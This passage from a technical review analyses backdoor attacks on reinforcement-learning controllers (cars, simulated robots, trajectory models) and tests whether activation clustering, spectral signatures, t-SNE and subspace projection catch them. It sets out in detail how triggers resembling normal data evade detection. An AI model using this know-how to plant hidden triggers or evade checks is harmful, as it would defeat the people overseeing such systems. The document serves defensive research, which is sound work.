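Here x is a candidate trigger, m is the mean of the genuine data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. A deviation adds little to the distance if genuine samples often deviate in the same way. For example, faster cars tend to keep longer gaps, so a high speed with a long gap is closer to m than the same speed with a short gap.

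The researchers set the limit at the 99th percentile of the genuine data, which was 26.98. The centre of the congestion trigger scored 15.48 and that of the insurance trigger 8.8, so both passed.

These figures are probably squared distances. The squared distance, averaged over the data used to compute m and Σ, always equals the number of variables, which is three here. If 1% of the samples had an unsquared distance above 26.98, their squares would be above 728, and they alone would push the average past 7. If the scores are squares, the congestion trigger's squared distance is about five times the average for genuine samples, and the insurance trigger's is about three times. At least 1% of the genuine samples lie further out than either trigger, but at most about a fifth lie as far out as the congestion trigger, so the triggers are within the normal range but not typical of it.

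The check also treats the genuine data as a single cluster, but traffic has at least two states, stop-and-go and smooth flow. A combination of speeds and gap that falls between them could score well even if it rarely occurs on the road.

### The two detection tests

For spectral signatures, Wang and colleagues pooled the 80,000 genuine and 800 triggered samples, split them into acceleration and deceleration sets by the controller's action, and projected each set onto its own top direction. In every case, the triggered samples' scores fell inside the distribution of the genuine ones. As with Breakout, the evidence is limited to plots, with no precision or recall figures.

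Splitting the samples by the sign of the action is a coarse form of the binning described earlier. If each set gets half the genuine samples and one set gets all the triggered ones, the poisoned share of that set rises to about 2%. The separation condition then requires a gap of about 17 standard deviations, which is hard to reach with tanh units. Their outputs lie between −1 and 1, so two vectors of 256 activations can be at most 32 apart, and the standard deviation of the clean activations along their widest direction could be at most about 1.8. The clean activations would exceed that limit if all 256 units moved up and down together with a standard deviation of just 0.12 each. The guarantee therefore probably didn't cover this controller, although the method can work without it.

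Activation clustering split the penultimate-layer activations into two clusters, but these didn't match the true division into genuine and triggered samples. The silhouette scores were similar, 0.74 for the genuine data and 0.75 for the poisoned data, which the researchers took as further evidence that the method could not detect their triggers.

Both scores are far above Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.10 to 0.15, so a defender who applied it would flag the genuine data as poisoned. A score of 0.74 means the activations already form two well-separated groups without any trigger. The groups may correspond to braking and accelerating, though Wang and colleagues don't say what they are. The threshold is also unreliable for image classifiers. In the *PiDAn* (2022) tests, a threshold of 0.10 caught more than half of the poisoned classes but also flagged about half of the clean ones.

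Comparing the genuine score with the poisoned one avoids having to choose a threshold, but the comparison has almost no power at a share of 1%. The silhouette score is an average over all 80,800 samples, of which only 800 are triggered. If adding them leaves the clusters unchanged, the average can move by less than 0.02. The score could change much more only if the triggered samples were far enough away to form their own cluster. By the k-means calculation above, with two equal clean groups and a share of 1%, they would have to be about five times as far from the clean groups as those groups are from each other. The comparison would probably have given much the same result for a far more unusual trigger.

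### Why the failures differ

The triggered share was about 40 times as high in the traffic test as in Breakout training, yet the backdoor left fewer detectable traces in the network. The type of trigger probably explains this. The Breakout patch is either present or absent, with nothing in between, so the network can respond to it with a distinct jump in its activations, as the three-cluster result suggests it did.

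The traffic trigger is a region in a continuous space of speeds and gaps, and the car often passes through neighbouring states. Because the network is a continuous function, states just outside the region produce activations close to those just inside it. The activations can change steeply at the boundary, but there need not be empty space between triggered and clean samples.

One of the two-lane experiments shows how gradual the boundary can be. The trigger was centred on speeds of 4.49 and 2.37 metres per second with a gap of 2.56 metres, and the planted action was an acceleration of 0.69 metres per second squared. When the attacker tried to activate the backdoor, the speeds were 3.80 and 1.81 and the gap was 2.08. The car accelerated at only 0.09 but still crashed. The clean controller braked at 0.98 in the same situation.

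The planted action could also help to hide the triggered samples. When a trigger makes the car accelerate gently, the network's penultimate activations must produce a gentle acceleration, as they do for many clean samples in the acceleration set. Triggered samples could still differ from these in directions that don't affect the action. But the spectral test would miss such a difference unless it showed up along the top direction, and clustering would miss it unless it were much larger than the gap between the two clean groups.

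It is unclear how much of the failure is due to the trigger and how much to the share of triggered samples, because Wang and colleagues didn't run the comparison that would separate the two. That would require a second controller with the same 800 triggered samples and a trigger well outside the normal range, such as a speed that no car on the ring ever reaches. They tested only triggers chosen to resemble genuine data, which favours the attacker. An attacker would make the same choice, so the test fairly represents a careful attack, but it provides little evidence about careless ones.

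The test also favours the defender because the researchers gave both methods 800 triggered samples. In the scenario that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker hands over a finished controller, so the user would never see those samples.

More recent attacks rely even more on ordinary behaviour. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in one member of a team of cooperating agents. In the strategy game StarCraft, the trigger is a short series of moves that an enemy unit makes near that agent, and the researchers report that the backdoor resisted existing defences. Activation clustering and spectral signatures can also fail when a larger share of the samples is triggered. Gong and colleagues ran both methods on robot controllers with 10% of the samples triggered, and the methods still missed most of them.

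## Robot controllers trained on poisoned datasets

Gong and colleagues ran a much larger experiment than the Breakout and traffic tests, and they report precision, recall and F1 scores, while those tests gave only plots. They introduced their attack, BAFFLE, in 2022 and tested it on four training algorithms. The version they presented at a security conference in 2024 covers nine algorithms on four tasks, with scores for both activation clustering and spectral signatures on each of the 36 combinations.

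### Four tasks and nine training algorithms

In three of the four tasks, a simulated robot has to move forward as fast as possible. Hopper is a hopping robot with 3 motors. Half-Cheetah and the two-legged Walker2D each have 17 sensor values and 6 motors. The sensor values are the positions, angles and speeds of the body parts. In the fourth task, Carla-Lane, the policy keeps a simulated car in its lane, using a 48-by-48-pixel colour image from the driver's point of view as input. The datasets hold 2 million records for Hopper, 1 million for each of the other robots and 100,000 for the car.

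The attacker poisoned 10% of each dataset. The trigger was a set of median velocity readings for the robots and a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the top left corner of the image, covering less than 1% of it, for the car. When the researchers showed the triggers to clean policies at every 20th step, returns fell by only 4.0% on the robots and 1.3% in the driving task. Under the same conditions, the poisoned policies' returns fell by 27.4% on average.

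A policy that learns from a log can't try an action to see what happens. Many algorithms train a second network to estimate the return of any action, and that network can badly overrate actions that never occur in the log. The nine algorithms differ mainly in how they deal with this. Behavioural cloning (BC) avoids the problem by copying the recorded actions. SAC-off has no remedy for it, because it applies a standard online training algorithm unchanged to a log. CQL adds a penalty to SAC that lowers the estimates for actions outside the data, and IQL never estimates the value of such actions. BCQ and PLAS-P use a separate generative model to propose plausible actions. AWAC, BEAR and TD3+BC keep the policy close to the recorded actions in other ways.

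### The detection procedure

Gong and colleagues took each policy's penultimate-layer activations on the mixture of normal and triggered observations and reduced them to three numbers per sample with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then ran k-means with two clusters and flagged a cluster as triggered if it held less than 35% of the samples.

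Gong and colleagues use a weaker version of the method that Chen and colleagues designed, pooling all the samples and keeping three components instead of ten. If the trigger moves the activations along a direction in which they otherwise vary little, the three components may not capture that direction. Gong and colleagues report no scores for clean policies, so it is unclear how often the 35% rule would raise a false alarm.

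The spectral method removed the highest-scoring samples, 1.2 times as many as there were triggered samples in the mixture. This choice of number helps the method, because a real defender doesn't know how many samples are triggered. It also caps precision at 83%, because even a perfect ranking would remove one clean sample for every five triggered ones.

### How many of the inspected samples carried the trigger

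The 10% figure applies to the training data. Gong and colleagues don't state the share of triggered samples in the mixture they inspected, so there is no chance level to compare the scores with. The published scores give some clues about that share.

Let e be the triggered share, p the precision, r the recall and f the fraction of all samples in the flagged cluster. Triggered samples inside the flagged cluster make up p × f of the data, and they also make up r × e, so

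f = r × e / p

For Walker2D with BC, the clustering precision was 10.0% and the recall 78.9%. If e was 10%, the flagged cluster held 79% of the samples, more than twice what the size rule allows. For the rule to hold, e could have been at most 4.4%. (The scores are averages over five runs, but the bound survives averaging because the rule applies to each run.)

Other scores suggest that 10% of the inspected samples carried the trigger. If a cluster is unrelated to the trigger, its precision equals the triggered share. In four of the 27 robot cases, the clustering precision was exactly 10.0%, while the recall ranged from 24% to 79%. This would be an odd coincidence if the share were 4%. The scores probably also include some clusters that were too large for the size rule.

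The spectral scores have a similar problem. Recall should be 1.2 times precision, because the number of removed samples is fixed at 1.2 times the number of poisoned ones. In most cases it roughly is, but in four cases recall is two to five times precision. With PLAS-P on Walker2D, for example, precision is 9.6% and recall is 50.2%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, unless the researchers removed far more samples than they describe.

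### The averages

Activation clustering had an average precision of 10.4% on Hopper, 5.1% on Half-Cheetah and 18.7% on Walker2D. Spectral signatures had 9.3%, 6.9% and 19.0%. If 10% of the samples contained the trigger, both methods were at about the chance level on Hopper, below it on Half-Cheetah and at nearly twice that level on Walker2D. Averaged over both methods, the F1 score was 0.14 on the robots, below the 0.18 for flagging every sample, and 0.34 in the driving task.

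A few of the published averages don't match the individual results. The nine clustering precisions for Hopper average 12.0%. The nine spectral precisions for driving average 19.6%, not the published 23.1%. These differences are too small to change the overall result.

If the share was 4.4% or lower, the Hopper averages would be at least twice the chance level. A defender would still discard about nine clean samples for every triggered one.

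### The same data, nine different results

Results differ greatly between algorithms, which the averages do not show. The table gives F1 scores for clustering, then for the spectral method. The last column gives each poisoned driving policy's return when the trigger is absent.

| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Driving | Driving return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 31 |
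| BC | 0.06 / 0 | 0.08 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 400 |
| BCQ | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0 | 0.16 / 0.42 | 0 / 0 | 221 |
| BEAR | 0.17 / 0 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0 / 0.05 | 22 |
| CQL | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 0.33 | 419 |
| IQL | 0.23 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0 | 420 |
| PLAS-P | 0.22 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0 | −34 |
| SAC-off | 0.23 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0 / 0 | 0.11 / 0.55 | −16 |
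| TD3+BC | 0 / 0.15 | 0 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.92 / 0.35 | 49 |

In the driving task with CQL, clustering found every triggered sample and flagged no clean ones. On Walker2D with CQL, its recall was 70% and its precision averaged 98.7% over five runs, which means that no run fell below 93.5%. With IQL on Walker2D, clustering caught all the triggered samples, but almost two thirds of the samples it flagged were clean. These two Walker2D results account for most of the apparent success on robots. Clustering's precision averaged 7.6% over the other 25 robot cases.

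A zero for clustering can mean that neither cluster was under the size limit or that the method flagged the wrong one. A zero is more surprising for the spectral method, which always removes samples. At a share of 10%, it removes 12% of the data, so removing the same number at random would catch about 12% of the triggered samples. In 13 of the 36 cases, the spectral method caught none. The triggered samples must have been close to the middle of the data along the top direction, as in the hidden-trigger images of Saha and colleagues. On the robots, the trigger itself may be the cause, because setting three readings to their medians removes their variation, which probably pulls the activations towards the centre as well.

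That can't explain the four zeros in the driving task, where the trigger was a white square. With IQL, clustering found all the triggered driving samples with 89.3% precision, and the spectral method found none. So the triggered samples formed a separate group, but the top direction apparently didn't separate them from the clean ones. K-means could use all three components, while the spectral method ranks samples along a single direction. Scoring along several directions might have caught them, but Gong and colleagues don't report trying it.

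### Is the white square the reason?

Gong and colleagues suggest that the driving scores were higher because a white patch differs sharply from the pixels around it, which makes the poisoned samples easier to identify. The data partly support this, since clustering had an F1 score of at least 0.68 for four of the nine driving policies but only one of the 27 robot policies.

In a later study, *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reran BAFFLE on the three robots with CQL, IQL and BCQ and compared it with their own attack. On Hopper with CQL, the policy poisoned by BAFFLE had a return of 951 without the trigger, compared with about 2,000 for a clean policy. Their own attack gave a return of 978 with BAFFLE's median trigger and 1,941 with their own trigger. They conclude that median values lie where normal data are densest, so the policy confuses normal states with triggered ones. If so,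 the activations of the two groups should overlap, as the low detection scores suggest.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, though, because the return on Hopper also collapsed when Zhao and colleagues made other changes. It fell to 997 when they kept their own trigger but used BAFFLE's method of choosing bad actions, and to 937 when they doubled their poisoned share to 10%. The median trigger is apparently only one of several changes that can ruin a Hopper policy.

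The patch also can't fully explain the driving scores. All nine driving policies learned from the same images with the same white square, yet clustering scored 0.12 or less on five of them. A trigger that is easy to see in the input doesn't necessarily separate the activations, because they depend on what the network has learned to do with the trigger.

### What the training algorithm changes

Clustering may work better on policies that learned their task well. BC, CQL and IQL produced the three best drivers, with returns of 400 or more, and clustering had F1 scores of 0.68 to 1.00 on all three. AWAC, BEAR, PLAS-P and SAC-off barely learned to drive, and their scores were at most 0.12. A policy that responds to little of the image may well not respond to the white square either. But TD3+BC had a return of only 49 and a score of 0.92, while BCQ had a return of 221 and a score of zero. The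 pattern disappears on Walker2D, where AWAC had the second-highest return (3,278) and a clustering score of 0.01, while IQL had half that return and a score of 0.53.

The strength of the backdoor doesn't predict detection either. On Walker2D, a 20-step trigger cut the TD3+BC policy's return from 2,946 to 796, and clustering scored 0.08. The same trigger cut the CQL policy's return from 3,507 to 1,656, and clustering scored 0.82. In the driving task, the trigger hardly affected the IQL policy, whose return fell from 420 to 379, yet clustering isolated the triggered samples almost perfectly. The policy had evidently learned to recognise the patch even though the patch did little to its driving. In Tran and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, a weakly learned backdoor left a fainter trace.

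CQL and SAC-off are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because CQL is essentially SAC with a penalty added. Clustering scored 0.82 with the penalty and zero without it on Walker2D, and 1.00 and 0.11 on the driving task. But SAC-off failed to learn either task properly, so the penalty changed the quality of the policy as well as its activations. On Half-Cheetah, CQL produced the best of the nine policies and the trigger cut its return from 4,700 to 1,710, but neither detection method found any triggered samples. Half-Cheetah and Walker2D have the same numbers of sensor values, motors and records, so these do not explain why the CQL policy's activations were separable on only one of the two robots.

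The low scores for BCQ and PLAS-P may have a simpler explanation. Both algorithms use more than one network to produce actions, including a generative model. Gong and colleagues recorded the penultimate layer of "the agent's network" but did not specify which network that was for each algorithm. If it was not the one that responds to the trigger, we can infer little about the backdoor from a low score.

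It is also unclear whether the five runs behind each score were five separately trained policies or five repetitions on one policy. If they were repetitions, each table entry describes a single network, and some of the variation between algorithms could be ordinary variation between training runs. CQL and IQL do take the top two places under clustering on both Walker2D and driving, which would be a notable coincidence if the algorithm made no difference. But results for the same algorithm can vary a lot between studies. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the 20-step trigger cut the BCQ policy's return on Walker2D from 2,883 to 1,185. In Zhao and colleagues' rerun, the return was 2,052 without the trigger and 2,015 with it, so the policy had hardly any backdoor to detect.

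The existing comparison changes the type of input, the amount of data and the network along with the trigger. To separate the trigger's effect from the algorithm's, someone would have to train the same nine algorithms on a robot with a conspicuous trigger, such as a velocity far outside the normal range, and on the driving task with an inconspicuous one.

### Network sizes

Gong and colleagues don't give the widths of their layers, so the best guide is the defaults of d3rlpy, their training library. For sensor values, both an older release and the current one default to two layers of 256 units. For images, d3rlpy uses an encoder based on a 2015 network for Atari games, whose last hidden layer has 512 units. Gong and colleagues also say they kept the settings of the benchmark that supplied their datasets, so some widths may differ from these defaults.

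If the robot policies used the defaults, all had 256 units in the penultimate layer, so width can't explain why clustering scored 0.82 with one algorithm and zero with another on the same robot. Width could explain some of the gap between the robots and the car, because the driving network was probably wider and began with convolutional layers. The traffic controller of Wang and colleagues also had 256 units in its last hidden layer, and neither method found its triggers.

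### Other defences on the same policies

Gong and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which needs no poisoned data. It searches for a small change to the input that pushes a network towards one particular output, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. It found a trigger in none of the nine Hopper policies, none of the Half-Cheetah policies, and one policy each for Walker2D and the driving task. The researchers think it found so few because their backdoor has no fixed target, so there is no single output to search for.

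At the reviewers' request, the researchers also tested a state-of-the-art defence, safe-subspace projection. With the trigger present at every 20th step, it helped some policies a great deal, but most gained little. The Half-Cheetah policy trained with BEAR recovered from a return of 3,090 to 4,021, close to its normal 4,100. On Walker2D, the trigger lowered the return by an average of about 580 points across eight of the algorithms, and projection restored about 70. Training the poisoned policies further on clean data didn't remove the backdoor either. After 50,000 additional training steps, a tenth of the original number, the average change in return under the trigger ranged from −0.9% to 8.1%, depending on the task.

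Newer attacks would probably make detection harder. Zhao and colleagues poison only 5% of the data, choosing the records that most influence training. Their trigger takes one reading that normally moves together with others and sets it to its 95th percentile without changing the others. Each value is plausible on its own, but the combination is rare, so the Mahalanobis distance that Wang and colleagues used might reveal it. Zhao and colleagues didn't run any detection method on their policies. In driving, *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents* (2025) dismisses pixel triggers as impractical on real roads and uses the movements of other vehicles instead. Its training data also include similar movements that must not set off the backdoor. The one trigger in the BAFFLE experiments that clustering could often find was a pixel trigger, which a real attacker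 would be least likely to use.

Yu and colleagues report that backdoored policies can be detected from the tails of their action distributions even when no trigger is present. If that holds for policies like these, a defender would not need triggered samples. To protect the dataset, Gong and colleagues recommend that the publisher release a cryptographic hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters a record, and that users compare it with the hash of their download. This exposes tampering by a third party, but it offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker.

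## Backdoors that force a chosen action

An action-level backdoor ties the trigger to one fixed action. On a robot with six motors, for example, the trigger might make the controller run all six at full power. The Breakout attack with a single target action and the traffic attack that made a car accelerate at a set rate were both action-level backdoors. In BAFFLE's robot backdoors, by contrast, the planted action changed from step to step because the goal was general failure.

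Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *UNIDOOR* that action-level backdoors give an attacker more control, because the attacker can choose exactly when the mistake happens and can pursue a new goal by changing when the trigger appears, without retraining the network. Repeatedly forcing one action can do a lot of damage. One of their policies balanced a pole on a cart for 495 steps on average, but for only about 10 when the trigger kept forcing a push to one side.

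In principle, a fixed target action should also make a backdoor easier to find, because binning the samples by action puts the triggered ones together. The triggered activations in the last hidden layer must also all lead to that action, which limits how much they can vary.

The attacker has to write the target action into some of the training records, because a policy with several motors almost never tries one exact combination of commands by chance. When Ma and colleagues left this step out on three simulated robots, their combined score for attack success and normal performance fell from 0.87 to 0.45. The rewritten commands lie within 0.025 of the target on every motor, so a defender who holds the records could search them for a dense cluster of nearly identical actions without looking at activations. The search would be less useful if the target were full power, which a clean policy may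 use often.

### Controllers that continue a sequence

Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, tested both activation methods on action-level backdoors in trajectory-optimization models. These models treat control as predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. The input covers about the last 20 steps of a run, with three items per step: the state, the action, and the return still to come. The user starts by asking for a high total return and, after each step, subtracts the reward the robot earned. The model then outputs the next action. It learns by copying the actions in a log, so its training doesn't maximise reward, and changing the rewards in the poisoned data had almost no effect on the attack.

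The attacker starts with a trained model and ten recorded runs. The trigger is a set of values added to three sensor readings of the latest state. The attacker alternates between adjusting these values and adjusting the model's weights until the trigger produces the target action and the model otherwise still copies the recorded actions. Dai and colleagues put the poisoned share at 0.3%, averaged over six tasks, but it is 1% for Half-Cheetah, which has only 1,000 recorded runs.

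Some target actions were much easier to plant than others. In a preliminary test on Walker2D, the researchers used a version of BAFFLE with a fixed target action and poisoned 10% of the recorded runs. The trigger worked 99% of the time when the target was full power on every motor and 11% of the time when it was zero. This is probably because motor commands are capped, so a network that overshoots full power still produces the target action, whereas zero requires precision. The defence tests used full power as the target, a single training seed and the Decision Transformer, the oldest of the three model types in the study. The trigger worked every time before any defence was applied, so a weakly learned backdoor can't explain the failures below.

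### Clustering and spectral analysis on three robots

Dai and colleagues tested activation clustering by following the procedure of the BAFFLE experiments and got 0% precision and 0% recall. To explain this, they plotted activations from a clean model and a backdoored model, and the two sets overlapped. But both models were processing clean runs, so the plot contains no triggered samples and can't show why clustering missed them.

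A better explanation for the zero precision and recall may be that k-means, with only two clusters, split the activations by type. The model holds activations for states, actions and returns, and these types differ from each other far more than a triggered state differs from a clean one. If Dai and colleagues pooled all three types, one cluster could hold a third of the activations, just under the 35% limit below which the BAFFLE procedure flags a cluster. Precision and recall would both be zero if that cluster held the actions or the returns, or if neither cluster was small enough to flag.

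This may be a weakness only of the set-up, although Dai and colleagues regard it as a fundamental weakness of trajectory-optimization models. The model takes its next action from the output at the position of the latest state, so a defender could cluster only the activations at that position. The researchers don't report trying this.

Unlike the method of Tran and colleagues, their spectral test learns the normal spread of activations from clean data, then flags any input whose activations deviate by more than a threshold. A defender could therefore fit it on clean rollouts and run it during operation. The table gives the share of triggered samples flagged (recall), followed by the share of clean samples flagged.

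| Threshold | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% / 8% | 100% / 37% | 1% / 32% |
| 1.5 | 0% / 5% | 100% / 15% | 0% / 12% |
| 2.0 | 0% / 4% | 100% / 3% | 0% / 4% |
| 2.5 | 0% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |
| 3.0 | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The thresholds are probably measured in standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, 32% of samples lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, 13% more than 1.5 and 5% more than two. The percentages for clean samples on Walker2D match these almost exactly.

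On Half-Cheetah, every triggered sample lay in a narrow band between 2 and 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, as one would expect if the trigger forces nearly the same activations each time. On Walker2D, the triggered samples were closer to the mean than the clean ones, with only 1% lying more than one standard deviation away, compared with about a third of the clean samples. On Hopper, every triggered sample was within one standard deviation. The backdoor worked perfectly on all three robots, but the triggered samples stood out along the measured direction only on Half-Cheetah.

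Even on Half-Cheetah, where detection succeeded, the method would be hard to use. At a threshold of 2.0, a defender would catch every triggered step and raise about 30 false alarms in a run of 1,000 steps. If the trigger appeared once in that run, about 3% of the alarms would be correct. A threshold of 2.5 eliminates the false alarms but also misses the triggered steps, and a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot tell which threshold is right.

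Pruning the neurons that respond most to the trigger lowered attack success to 33% at best, and by then the return had dropped to 38% of a clean model's. Pruning this way also requires knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning worked much better. After 10,000 more training steps on ten clean runs, attack success on Half-Cheetah was 4% and the return was 92% of normal, although the triggered actions stayed fairly close to the target.

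### A backdoor that is not in use

The overlapping plot is instead relevant to whether a backdoor is visible in the activations before the trigger appears. Ma and colleagues made the same comparison for six control tasks, including the cart and pole, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker, using small policies with 64 units per hidden layer. They used t-SNE to plot the activations of benign policies and of backdoored policies running without the trigger, and they describe the two sets as indistinguishable. The states that the policies visited over 10,000 steps were also nearly identical.

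t-SNE draws high-dimensional points on a flat plane. It works out from the distances between points how likely each pair are to be neighbours, then moves the points around the plane until the neighbour relations there match as closely as possible. The picture is therefore mostly about which points are close together, and the gaps between groups mean much less.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters. If dormant backdoors moved the activations to a clearly separate region, a plot would probably reveal it. But activations that overlap in the plot may still differ. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of well-clustered datasets whose clusters t-SNE fails to show at any setting. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that readers can't infer from the plot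 how strong a cluster is or how extreme an outlier is. A small, consistent shift in a few units could disappear in the plot, although a simple classifier trained on the activations might detect it. The classifier's held-out accuracy would be much stronger evidence than a plot.

There is also some evidence that dormant backdoors sometimes affect behaviour. On a simulated hopper, the policies that Ma and colleagues backdoored reached 82% of the reference score without the trigger. Policies from another attack, which rarely planted the backdoor successfully, reached 98%. A policy that scores noticeably worse must be choosing different actions in at least some states. The t-SNE comparison covers six other tasks, in which the backdoored policies lost less performance.

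### What a buyer could do with clean rollouts

If the t-SNE results hold, a company that buys a finished controller and records its activations in a trusted environment will see hardly any sign of the backdoor. The buyer also can't repeat the comparison, because it has no benign version of the same network. Training a clean policy wouldn't solve this, because hidden units in separately trained networks don't correspond to each other. The seventh unit in one may respond to the pole's angle and the seventh in the other to the cart's position, so even two clean policies could look very different in a joint plot. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem because their backdoored model was an edited copy of the clean one, which also makes overlap in the plot more likely.

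The drift in action probabilities that Yu and colleagues measure may still reveal a dormant backdoor. In Atari games, backdoored policies had more widely scattered drift scores than clean ones, and the detector's area under the ROC curve was above 0.90 in every game. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two findings may both be true, since they concern different attacks, and a shift in rare, extreme probabilities might not be visible in a plot of activations. To detect the shift, though, the buyer still needs averages from a policy known to be clean, because the suspect policy's own averages would already include it. The single-agent score also sums over a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a controller that sets motor forces.

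Clean rollouts are more useful as a baseline for judging later behavior. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to the suspect policy's states and actions in a clean environment, then uses it during operation to judge how unfamiliar each new state and action is. A Gaussian process gives an uncertainty with every prediction, and the uncertainty grows where it has seen little data. The defender needs no access to the network's weights or activations and doesn't have to wait for the end of a run. Across seven games, the average area under the ROC curve was about 0.86, both for triggers inserted into the observation and for triggers that consist of an opponent's moves. That is well above chance, but a detector at this level could still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare.

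A buyer with a simulator could also look for the trigger itself. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches an opponent's possible move sequences for one that gives the suspect policy a low return. It counts any such sequence as a trigger, so it would also flag ordinary weaknesses in the policy. A hopping robot has no opponent, so the search would have to run over sensor values instead. For the TrojanTO attack, it would have to cover three unknown readings, each on a continuous scale.

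### Projection on the same robots

Projection requires less from the buyer. It removes from each observation the directions along which clean data vary little. Dai and colleagues used between ten clean runs and the full dataset to find the directions along which the states varied most, and kept the top five, eight or ten. Before the defence, the trigger always worked and the models reached 80 to 92% of a clean model's return. The table gives the range of results after the defence, averaged over the three robots.

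| Directions kept | Attack success | Return, relative to a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 1–2% |
| 8 | 0% | 1–8% |
| 10 | 9–33% | 5–16% |

Projection stopped the attack in most settings, but it left the robots unable to move properly. Dai and colleagues think the method's central assumption, that clean states occupy a small subspace, probably fails for continuous sensor values. If so, the projection removes information the controller needs along with the trigger.

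The Hopper results suggest that removing a single direction can sharply reduce a policy's return. Hopper has 11 sensor values, so keeping ten directions removes only one. With the full dataset, the average return at that setting was 4.9% of normal, so Hopper's return can't have been above 15% even if the other two robots scored nothing. The direction that varies least in clean data may be one the controller depends on heavily. On the cart, a good policy keeps the pole almost upright, so the pole's angle barely changes, but the policy can't balance the pole without that input.

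The explanation can't hold for all continuous states, though, because projection did far less harm in the BAFFLE experiments on the same robots. The models differ, and a trajectory-optimization model bases each action on a history of earlier states, so errors in the projected states could accumulate. The number of directions may matter just as much. Half-Cheetah and Walker2D have 17 sensor values, and Dai and colleagues never kept more than ten directions. Tests that keep 14 or 16 directions would show whether any setting removes the trigger and leaves the robot able to walk.

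## Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the projection defence that later left Dai and colleagues' robots barely able to move. It was first developed for policies that play video games, and is meant for a user who downloads a finished policy and can't afford to train another. The user also needs clean rollouts, which the buyer of a driving policy could record over a few days in a closed test facility.

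### The procedure

The defence is a filter placed in front of the policy. The user builds it once and applies it at every time step.

1. Run the untrusted policy in the clean environment for n episodes and take one observation s from each. The guarantee below requires independent observations, although about 2n correlated ones also worked in practice.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these observations, Σ = (1/n) · (sum of s sᵀ over all samples).
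3. Find the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of Σ and their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of observations, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the clean data along that direction.
4. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. Together they span the safe subspace.
5. During operation, project every new observation onto the safe subspace and give the result to the unchanged policy.

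As a formula, the filtered policy is

π_safe(s) = π(P s), with P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_d u_dᵀ

The formula in step 2 gives the covariance only if the average observation is zero, which Bharti and colleagues assume to simplify the mathematics. Robot sensor readings rarely average zero. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which adapts the defence to a radio network controller, subtracts the average clean observation first. Without this step, the leading direction may point mostly towards the average observation.

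The filter neither reads nor changes the policy's weights, so the user doesn't need access to them. Projecting an observation of D numbers takes about D² multiplications, which is 289 for a robot with 17 sensor values but about 800 million for the stack of images that an Atari policy takes as input.

### An example with three sensors

An invented example shows the arithmetic. As in the traffic experiments, a controller reads its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead (the lead car) and the gap between them. Here all three readings are differences from their averages, in metres per second and metres. Suppose the clean observations have this covariance matrix:

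| | Own speed | Lead speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Lead speed | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two speeds have a correlation of 0.95 because cars in a line speed up and slow down together. The direction of greatest variance is (0.71, 0.71, 0), where both speeds rise together, with a variance of 8. The second direction is the gap alone, (0, 0, 1), with a variance of 2. In the third, (0.71, −0.71, 0), one car speeds up while the other slows down, with a variance of 0.2. The defender keeps the first two directions and drops the third.

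Suppose the true readings are (1.0, 1.2, 0.5) and the attacker adds a trigger of (2, −2, 0), so the observation becomes (3.0, −0.8, 0.5). Its component along the first direction is 0.71 × 3.0 − 0.71 × 0.8 = 1.56, and 1.56 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) is (1.1, 1.1, 0). Adding the gap component, (0, 0, 0.5), gives the filtered observation (1.1, 1.1, 0.5). The filter replaces both speeds with their average and leaves the gap unchanged. The table shows the result for this trigger and two others.

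| Trigger added | Observation | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1.0, 1.2, 0.5) | (1.1, 1.1, 0.5) |
| (2, −2, 0) | (3.0, −0.8, 0.5) | (1.1, 1.1, 0.5) |
| (2, 0, 0) | (3.0, 1.2, 0.5) | (2.1, 2.1, 0.5) |
| (0, 0, 3) | (1.0, 1.2, 3.5) | (1.1, 1.1, 3.5) |

The filter removes the trigger (2, −2, 0) completely, so the policy acts as if it weren't there. When the attacker changes only the car's own speed, the filter leaves half the change in that speed and moves the other half to the other speed. A change to the gap passes through unaltered, even if the reading is 300 metres, because the filter doesn't limit how far an observation can lie along a direction it keeps.

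The filter also does harm when there is no trigger. If the lead car brakes suddenly and its speed drops by 2, the filtered readings show both cars slowing by 1. The policy loses the difference between the two speeds, which shows that the gap is about to close. Like the pole's angle on the cart, this difference stays small in clean data, but the policy needs it.

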